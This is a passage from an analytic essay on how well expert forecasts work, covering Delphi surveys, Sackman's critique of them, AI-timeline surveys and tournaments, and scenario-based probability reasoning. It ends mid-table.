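The largest dataset on convergence comes from Japan. In September 2014, 4,309 experts answered questions about 932 topics. In October the organisers showed them the combined results and asked again, and 1,933 replied. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds, counting any shift of more than a year as a change.

| | When the technology will exist | When society will use it |
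|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers narrowed | 41% of topics | 57% |
| Spread widened | 9% | 9% |
| Median moved later | 22% | 25% |
| Median moved earlier | 6% | 6% |

The spread of answers narrowed for about half of the topics, and the middle half of the answers often ended up spanning about five years. Most of the medians that changed became later by two or three years. Yokoo and Koshiba conclude that the first-round answers were slightly optimistic, but they had no actual dates to compare the answers with.

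People kept 85% of their dates for when a technology would exist, moved 11% towards the most common answer and moved about 5% away from it. Those who had given early dates tended to move them later, and those who changed a date after 2030 mostly moved it earlier, often by five or ten years or more. We would expect this if the outliers were less well informed, but also if they disliked being outliers.

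Dropout also makes changes between rounds harder to interpret. Earlier Japanese surveys had kept more than 80% of their respondents for the second round, but this one kept only 45%. The spread of answers also narrowed on 40–50% of topics among people who answered both times, so repetition did have an effect of its own. But Yokoo and Koshiba found that the first answers of those who stayed and those who left generally differed more than the results of the two rounds did. Small groups differ by chance, so this does not prove that the people who left held distinctive views, but it does mean that a shift between rounds can reflect who was still answering.

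The organisers decided to base their main analysis on the first round, reversing decades of practice, because they worried about losing foresight that only a few people had. In 1986, some respondents to a national survey suggested in written comments that high-temperature superconductors might come early. Scientists discovered such materials a few months later, but the survey's combined result had not reflected those comments.

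### Sackman's critique and the replies

Sackman reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and thought the method failed nearly all of the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. His first complaint was that many questions were too vague to have a definite answer. RAND's organisers had admitted the same about their own questions.

He also objected that nobody defined an expert. He found no study that listed the training and experience that qualified each panellist. Organisers tended to recruit people they knew, and promised them anonymity, so readers could not check for vested interests. His worst example was a Delphi survey for the US government on how much asbestos workers could safely breathe. According to a magazine report he cites, all but one of the health experts had been paid consultants to the asbestos industry or received research support from it. The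 exception, a Dr Selikoff, saw no sense in guessing when studies of asbestos workers' deaths had already shown the effects.

Sackman objected most fundamentally to the consensus itself, which he called "manipulated group suggestion". Once panellists have seen how the others answered, their judgments are no longer independent, and the usual statistical tests do not apply. Panellists who are critical of the survey may also leave early. In a study for Bell Canada, Michael Bedford had found that those who dropped out were more critical of the survey than those who stayed.

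Sackman estimated how precise a Delphi date was likely to be by comparing two panels of experts that had independently dated the same 55 events. The differences between their medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years, which a supporter of Delphi had called highly consistent. Sackman replied that it left a margin of about seven years on either side, which is a lot for events expected within twenty years. He overstated the margin somewhat, because the difference between two medians contains the errors of both. If the panels were equally reliable, the margin for each is about five years. This measures only whether another panel would give a similar date, and both panels could be wrong.

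Delphi's defenders conceded many of the faults but blamed them on poor practice. Linstone and Turoff's handbook, published in the same year as Sackman's book, describes Delphi as more of an art than a science. Its closing checklist of pitfalls includes "illusory expertise", "sloppy execution" and "overselling". Sackman anticipated the reply that Delphi is a tool and so doesn't need to be validated each time someone uses it. He answered that this is true of rulers and weighing scales but not of questionnaires, because their results depend on how the organisers administer them.

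Rowe and Wright later made a stronger defence of Delphi. They argue that most experiments are a poor test of the method because they used students instead of experts, asked trivia questions instead of posing real problems, and gave participants medians instead of reasons. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the experiments that favoured Delphi and those that did not. Large national surveys are also closer to these experiments than to the ideal, because they struggle to collect and pass on reasons.

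Organisers can partly guard against conformity by stopping once the answers have settled, even if they are still far apart. Rowe and Wright think three rounds are generally enough, and that it is a mistake to add more to force a consensus when people have good reasons to disagree. For instance, experts and superforecasters who debated the risks of AI at length still disagreed afterwards.

### Whether specialists do better on their own topics

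Sackman argued that specialists do not forecast better than other people, at least for complex social events, which would count against the idea that well-informed members pull a group towards the truth. When his students ranked RAND's 1964 events in the order they expected them to happen, their rankings had a correlation of about 0.70 with the experts'. Bedford found few differences between 25 housewives' and 26 experts' forecasts about communications in the home.

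These comparisons show that laypeople and experts gave similar answers, not how accurate either group was. Two of the studies Sackman cites did measure accuracy, and in both the better-informed people were slightly ahead. In a 1950 study of short-term predictions by 26 people, the half who scored higher on a test of general knowledge were right 56% of the time, and the other half 50%. In Campbell's economic forecasts, the more experienced participants were more accurate in 20 comparisons and the less experienced in 10, with two ties. Sackman dismissed both results as small or statistically weak, which they are, but studies with so few participants could easily produce such results even if better-informed people had a real advantage.

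Experts may benefit more from a second round when the questions are in their own field. In an experiment by Jolson and Rossow (1971), which Rowe and Wright describe, computer company staff and naval personnel estimated the answers to factual questions inside and outside their own fields. Over the rounds, their accuracy rose on questions in their own field and fell on the others. When nobody on a panel knows much, the panel's average only combines guesses, so moving towards it does little to improve accuracy.

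In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) used evidence from Japan's fifth survey of long-range technology and found that limiting the panels to experts would make the results more reliable. But they wrote five years after the survey, which looked thirty years ahead, so most of its forecasts could not yet be checked. Rowe and Wright report that other reviewers have found expertise more useful for judging the present state of a field than for predicting how it will change.

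Organisers usually identify specialists by asking people to rate their own expertise. Yokoo and Koshiba report that in Japan's tenth survey, about 60% of respondents rated their expertise on a topic as low, and only 10–20% rated it as high. Selecting people who rate themselves highly would help only if such ratings are valid, and the evidence on this is mixed. RAND's researchers first found that students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a question did no better than the whole group. The researchers later reported an improvement, but only after setting conditions that Sackman considered arbitrary, such as a minimum of seven people in each subgroup. Of the later Delphi experiments that Rowe and Wright list, two suggest that self-ratings have some value and four found no relationship with actual expertise.

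In one marketing experiment, Larreché and Moinpour (1983) found that selecting the most expert people by an outside measure made the group's estimate more accurate, but selecting the most confident people did not. Rowe and Wright still recommend giving every panellist equal weight, because organisers seldom have enough past forecasts from each person to build such a measure.

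## How expert forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts of human-level AI are almost as old as the field, and the early ones were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions whose dates had already passed.

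Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed specialists for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The specialists' median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and again in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Some of the milestones in the 2016 survey can now be checked. Researchers expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, which looks about right. They expected it to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and chatbots were writing passable ones by 2023. They also expected it to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no machine could match a shop worker's speed that year. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, only in about 2050. That now looks far too late, because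 in 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. These are only four of about thirty milestones, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate, but they include large errors in both directions.

### Two questions and a 56-year gap

The best-known result of these surveys is the year by which respondents collectively put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey, gives that year for all four surveys. Each survey also asked when machines could take over every occupation.

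| Survey taken | Even chance that machines can do every task | Years ahead | Even chance that every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | after 2100 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The predicted date for cancer treatment kept receding in Japan's surveys, but the date in the AI surveys came closer. The expected wait fell by 27 years in the eight years between the first survey and the last. Progress evidently surprised many researchers, but that doesn't show that 2042 is correct.

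If a panel takes full account of the news each time, its next revision should be as likely to move a date later as earlier. All three revisions of the date by which AI could do every task moved it earlier. That would happen by chance one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that researchers adjust too slowly. In 2023 the organisers also widened the survey from authors at two publication venues to authors at six, so some of that year's 12-year shift towards an earlier date may come from asking different people.

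The gap between the two questions is harder to explain. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence, the subject of the first question, as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Full automation of labour, the subject of the second, is achieved when, for any occupation, machines *could be built* to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

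Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later. The organisers assign the questions at random, so differences between the groups who answered are unlikely to explain the gap.

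*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the later date to a requirement for economic deployment as well as capability. The definition doesn't require deployment, though respondents may have assumed it did. Perhaps people think of tests that AI systems keep passing when they read "every task", and of nurses and judges when they read "every occupation". According to Portfolio, the researchers who wrote the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

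The gap has shrunk from 105 years in 2022, but it is still almost three times the 19 years that the headline date has moved since 2016. The headline date of 2042 therefore depends heavily on how the question was worded. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), the organisers' own report, describes leaving the occupation question out of the headline figure as a bias.

Analysts also have to choose how to combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Some respondents are given the years and estimate the probabilities, and others do the reverse. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analyst fits a continuous curve to each respondent's answers and then combines the curves. When he pooled the answers to both questions from the 2023 survey, the combined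 forecast reached 50% in 2073, 26 years later than the published 2047.

### Who answered

For the latest survey, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. Portfolio reports 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. The organisers removed people invited by mistake, which left 1,580. They collected the answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026.

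A low response rate biases a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who do not. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the organisers tried to prevent this. They paid respondents, sent many reminders and kept the invitation vague about the topic. In 2023, when 15% of invitees took part, they also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women were about two thirds as likely to reply as the average invitee. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for their under-representation would bring the forecast date forward slightly.

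Those who ran the survey think it probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues used to find invitees. These researchers may well expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

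Company staff see unreleased systems and know how quickly their own work is changing. They have also chosen to work on AI, and many will profit if it succeeds. The surveys asked different groups different questions, so nobody can use the 91% to calculate how far the 2042 date would move. The organisers don't claim that their dates are highly reliable, and AI Impacts recommends treating them as rough estimates and a reason for closer analysis.

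### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts of scores on standard AI tests are much easier to check. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised forecasting contests, with prizes, on several of these tests. Forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH by June 2022. The best system solved 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected a score of 57%, and the best system scored about 68%.

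A much broader test began as those results came in. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred:

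| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are closely related, because faster progress in large language models raised all of them, so they may amount to little more than one large surprise. If they had been unrelated, the chance of all four occurring together would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'.

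Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

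In both areas, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

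Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and such baselines do well on those. Scores on the AI tests rose quickly, so assuming no change would have been a very poor forecast there. The average over 38 questions is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone did on the AI questions.

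Pooling the participants' forecasts by taking their median raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who does better than five in six of the others. The pooled forecasts may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but they were no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Pooling did not correct the AI forecasts, because both groups had made the same mistake.

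The next large group of questions closes in 2030. On one of them, specialists gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's forecasters gave their answers in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so their errors might reflect what people knew then. The same institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The first questions went out in the summer of 2025. Participants give ranges as well as central estimates, and explain their reasoning.

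*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between people. For example, the median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and the bottom quarter at 30%.

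AI systems soon exceeded some of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts had expected.

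The percentages make the jump look larger than it was, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four leading systems before it had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. Even so, the forecast for 2026 had already proved wrong around the start of the year.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast results on a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks that a system completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Forecasting Research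 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained. Since a record can only rise, the forecasts could still turn out too low but not much too high.

The same survey asked about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

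These forecasts are conditional, so the year by which the experts see an even chance of AGI is later than 2050. Someone who holds all the median views gives the condition an 80% chance of being met, so their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The median conditional probability is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the overall even-chance year around 2057. That is 15 years later than the 2042 date from the AI Impacts survey, even though this question leaves out physical work. As with the two AI Impacts questions, it is hard to explain the gap by how difficult the tasks in each question are.

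### Comparing several groups of forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and member of this panel, compared forecasts from several groups with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He found company leaders somewhat too optimistic, and reckoned that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

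| Forecast | Forecaster | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most of the panel | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

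*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast within a few years. It predicted faster progress than almost any other forecast, but still underestimated revenue. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a development that the scenario places 18 months ahead would take 20 to 26 months.

Todd had argued publicly in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he benefits if the optimists prove right. He also scored his own forecasts, as Hines did for 2025. But he reports his misses, and most of the outcomes are published numbers that others can check. Some details remain uncertain. For example, he gives a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% by the end of 2025, while the panel's organisers report 33%. Both figures are far above the median forecast.

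His ranking of the groups may not last. In the panel's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the experts expected this by 2030. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society more than the experts had. People with good forecasting records seem to have made forecasts that were too low at first and then revised them faster than the experts did.

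The largest errors were in mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 22 years and to solve a problem like the Millennium problems in 27 years, or about 2050. A year later, the forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054. Todd's estimate was bolder, a 7% chance by December 2027.

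In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its systems had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Full verification could take years, but Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems. In November, thezvi reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

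A strict judge might wait for mathematicians to accept these results, or object that a person took part in the second. Substantial help from AI counts under the panel's question, but it may not under the AI Impacts milestone. Even a strict judge would find it hard to defend 2054. The researchers' forecast moved to a later date shortly before the breakthroughs, much as Japan's experts forecast livestock cloning for 2015 just before Dolly the sheep.

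### Correcting for the error

From Steinhardt's contests to the 2026 panel, forecasters repeatedly underestimated how fast AI scores would rise. This pattern may not reflect a steady bias that one can simply adjust for.

Halving the wait in every forecast would improve those that were too late but worsen those that were too early, so a reader would have to know in advance which ones to shorten. The date experts gave for the coding score would move from the end of 2030 to the middle of 2028, which is still more than two years too late, and the date for Putnam-level mathematics would move from 2050 to 2033. But the date for laundry folding, which was already too early, would move from 2022 to 2019, and Simon's date for machines that can do any work, also too early, would move from 1985 to 1975.

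In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. Other companies later ran driverless taxis in several American cities, so the technology was feasible, but Musk's date was far too early. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious and expected machines to drive trucks as well as humans do by 2027. Part of the difference is probably that Musk was selling cars.

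Economic results have so far given little support to optimists about AI progress. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. His forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, although his forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was much too low. An AI system can improve quickly on a test while companies are still working out how to use it, who is liable for its mistakes and whether customers want it.

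The company leaders' longer-range forecasts remain mostly untested. Wladawsky-Berger reports that they expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the expert panel does. The earliest of these dates has almost passed, but whether it was met depends on how human-level AI is defined, and the leaders rarely define it. Todd's finding that they were only a little too optimistic is based on shorter-range claims, so it would be risky to assume that the same small delay applies to human-level AI.

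The underestimates were in forecasts of what AI systems could do on well-defined mental tasks within a few years, during a period of unusually fast progress. It seems justified to move the dates earlier and widen the ranges of similar forecasts. The record gives no such reason to choose earlier dates in forecasts about physical work or changes in society, and whether people keep control of AI depends on laws, companies and governments as well as on what AI systems can do.

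Forecasters can also correct themselves, and a reader who then adjusts their figures for past errors will overshoot. Todd attributes his early errors partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He had placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025 he had switched to the faster trend, and he reports that his forecasts improved. The panel's task-length forecasts from spring 2026 suggest that many other forecasters had not yet switched.

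AI progress may now be speeding up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI systems were helping with the research. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

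Several prominent forecasters have since brought their dates forward. Mother Jones reports that *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027. He may be right, and forecasters who moved their dates earlier over the past five years usually became more accurate. But people who have underestimated the pace of progress several times in a row have a strong reason to make their next forecast bold, and if progress slows in 2027, the same adjustment will make them overestimate it.

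## What scenarios do to a forecast

Forecasters use scenarios such as *AI 2027* to widen the range of futures that planners consider. They also use scenarios to set conditions in survey questions, such as how likely something is if AI progress turns out to be rapid.

An unlikely scenario can still be useful to planners. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they consider one unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. It recommends that governments plan for an early arrival of AGI in the same way and decide in advance which events should make them rethink, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own.

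But no government can prepare equally for every scenario, so planners still need a rough idea of how likely each one is and what would follow from it.

### Joining conditional forecasts

Suppose a survey asks an expert how likely it is that unemployment in her country will exceed 10% before 2035. The organisers describe scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. She estimates how likely each scenario is, and then how likely unemployment is to exceed 10% if that scenario occurs.

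| AI progress | Probability of the scenario | Chance of high unemployment in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Rapid | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 12.5% |

Her overall probability is the sum of the products. In symbols,

P(*X*) = Σ P(*Sᵢ*) × P(*X* | *Sᵢ*)

where *X* is the event, *Sᵢ* is each scenario in turn, and the bar means "given". The rapid scenario supplies almost half of the total although she thinks it is the least likely of the three. The sum is valid only if the scenarios do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

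The formula also reveals contradictory estimates. If the expert had separately put the overall chance of high unemployment at 4%, her estimates would conflict, because the rapid scenario alone contributes 6 percentage points.

When a panel forecasts with scenarios, the organisers should work out each expert's overall probability before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and high unemployment a 60% chance if rapid progress happens, while a second expert gives 10% for each. The chance of both happening is 30% for the first expert and 1% for the second, which averages to 15.5%. If the organisers instead average the answers to each question first, they get 30% and 35%, which multiply to 10.5%. This second method ignores the fact that the expert who thinks rapid progress is more likely also thinks it is more likely to cause high unemployment.

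A conditional forecast does not show what would happen if somebody brought the condition about. For example, unemployment might be higher under rapid progress partly because both tend to occur when companies are cutting costs. Decision-makers usually want to know what their own choices would change, so the RAND review recommends asking how a forecast differs under different policies. They can learn little about whether a treaty would help from a single forecast of a 20% chance of some disaster. Forecasts of 10% with the treaty and 25% without it are more useful, provided the experts base the difference on the treaty's effect and not just on the calmer world in which governments would sign one.

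Forecasters can also use the arithmetic to see which questions are worth asking. If the expert in the table learned that progress had been rapid, her forecast would rise from 12.5% to 40%, so early evidence about the pace of progress is valuable to her. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with sets of linked questions of this kind, called conditional trees, including one about AI.

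### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Adding detail to a scenario can lower its probability but never raise it. A story with five steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones have happened, has a 33% chance of coming true in full. With ten such steps, the chance is 11%. Yet readers often find a more detailed story more likely, because the details make it easier to picture.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned about discrimination as a student. They judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more likely, but 85% of people chose it, according to *A Computational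 Theory of Subjective Probability* (2014). Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well a description fits a stereotype. The rankings by probability and by fit correlated at 0.98.

Professional forecasters can also judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, describes an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its event was a special case of the first group's.

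Each analyst saw only one statement, so none contradicted himself. The first group may not have thought of Poland. If an invasion was the most likely cause of a break in relations, mentioning it gave the second group useful information, and the first group's estimate was too low. The best argument for using scenarios in planning is that they can remind forecasters of causes they overlooked. However, the experiment cannot show whether the longer statement corrected an oversight or just made a better story.

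The effect is not universal either. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) says that the Linda example was designed to produce the fallacy, which does not occur with most conjunctions. It attributes the pattern of errors to random variation in people's estimates. If one event has a probability of 5% and a more detailed version of it 4.5%, small random errors will often reverse their order. But errors of the same size in both directions would do this at most half the time, so they cannot alone explain the 85%.

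### When every outcome becomes more likely

In experiments reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had specialists estimate the chances of several futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec. Thinking through scenarios that led to particular outcomes raised the probabilities they gave those outcomes. They did not lower the probabilities of rival outcomes enough to compensate, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one.

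The effect was stronger among the people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were the better forecasters in his main study, but their openness probably hurt them here because they could see some merit in every story.

Suppose an expert starts with a 60% chance that a country stays as it is, a 25% chance of reform and a 15% chance of break-up. After reading a detailed story about each outcome, she says 65%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 135%. An organiser can divide each figure by 1.35 to bring the total back to 100%, giving about 48%, 30% and 22%. The exercise has still moved 12 points from the status quo to reform and break-up. This is an improvement if the stories reminded her of real possibilities she had neglected, but her first answers were better if the stories were only vivid.

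Many surveys require the answers to add up to 100%, which prevents an impossible total but hides how much the scenarios have inflated each figure. Organisers can measure this inflation by asking a random half of the panel for probabilities before they read the scenarios, then comparing their answers with the other half's.

### Grading *AI 2027*

A published scenario makes a forecast that people can partly check. *AI 2027* has checked its own forecast by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in its scenario. Suppose the scenario has a test score rising steadily for a year, and at the end of that year the real score has reached only the scenario's level for month eight. Real progress has then moved at 8/12, or about 67%, of the scenario's pace.

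The authors estimated that, on their quantitative predictions for 2025, overall progress ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later put the figure nearer 75%. These are respectable results for a scenario that many readers considered wild, and most old forecasters never published such a check. But the authors chose which measures to include and how to combine them, and they have an interest in the result.

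An independent grader could remove that problem and still not learn how likely the rest of the scenario is. Its early chapters describe better AI agents and growing revenue, which many less dramatic futures also contain. Suppose a reader had given the fast scenario a 20% chance at the start. If results like those of 2025 had an 80% chance of occurring in a fast world and a 60% chance in a slower one, seeing them should raise her probability only to 25%:

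0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.25

The pace may not stay constant either. In the scenario, AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, so a small early delay could grow if that feedback is weaker than the authors assumed, or shrink if it is stronger. The scenario also has two endings, and humanity loses control of AI in one of them. Measuring the pace doesn't show which ending is more likely. To test the authors' probabilities, a grader would need many separate dated forecasts, each with its own probability.

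### A question about the panel itself

The first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025, described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and shortens years of research to weeks or days. That November, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert put the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario at 23%, and the slow one at 28%.

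The organisers had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The answer is a predicted share of votes, which can differ a great deal from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose a panellist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, he expects 85% of the panel to recognise it. If it does not, he expects 10% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. His average forecast of the vote is

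0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%

which is higher than his probability. Another panellist might be sure that progress will be moderate and that a quarter of her colleagues will exaggerate it. She would also answer 25%, although she sees no chance of rapid progress at all. Nobody can work back from the answer to the belief.

A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem soon after publication. A writer known as titotal then worked through the mathematics and discussed it with the organisers, who changed the report. It now gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert thinks will choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard had also pointed out that the original summary sometimes left out the words "best matching", and the organisers accepted that too. The scenario closest to reality may still be far from it, so a 23% chance of being the closest is a much weaker claim than a 23% chance of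 coming true.

The corrected wording describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show how respondents understood it. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had answered as if the question were about the probability of the scenario. If others did the same, the 23% mixes two different quantities. The question was one of 18 in the panel's first three surveys, but it was the one most directly about AI progress.

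The organisers had good reason to use the unusual wording, because they want to score the panel and can count votes in 2030 even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. titotal suggested asking for both figures, so that one shows what the experts believe and the other can be scored.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expects much less progress has to choose "slow" as the closest match, and seeing such achievements labelled slow may raise others' expectations. One of the organisers replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The organisers could measure how the scenarios affect forecasts by giving a random half of the panel a list that starts with almost no progress.

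### Disagreeing about AI or about its effects

Two economists may expect different growth rates because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how better AI would affect the economy. A reader can tell which from conditional forecasts, but not from a single growth forecast. In the next table, all four economists expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress.

| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall growth forecast |
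|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 50% | 8% | 5.0% |
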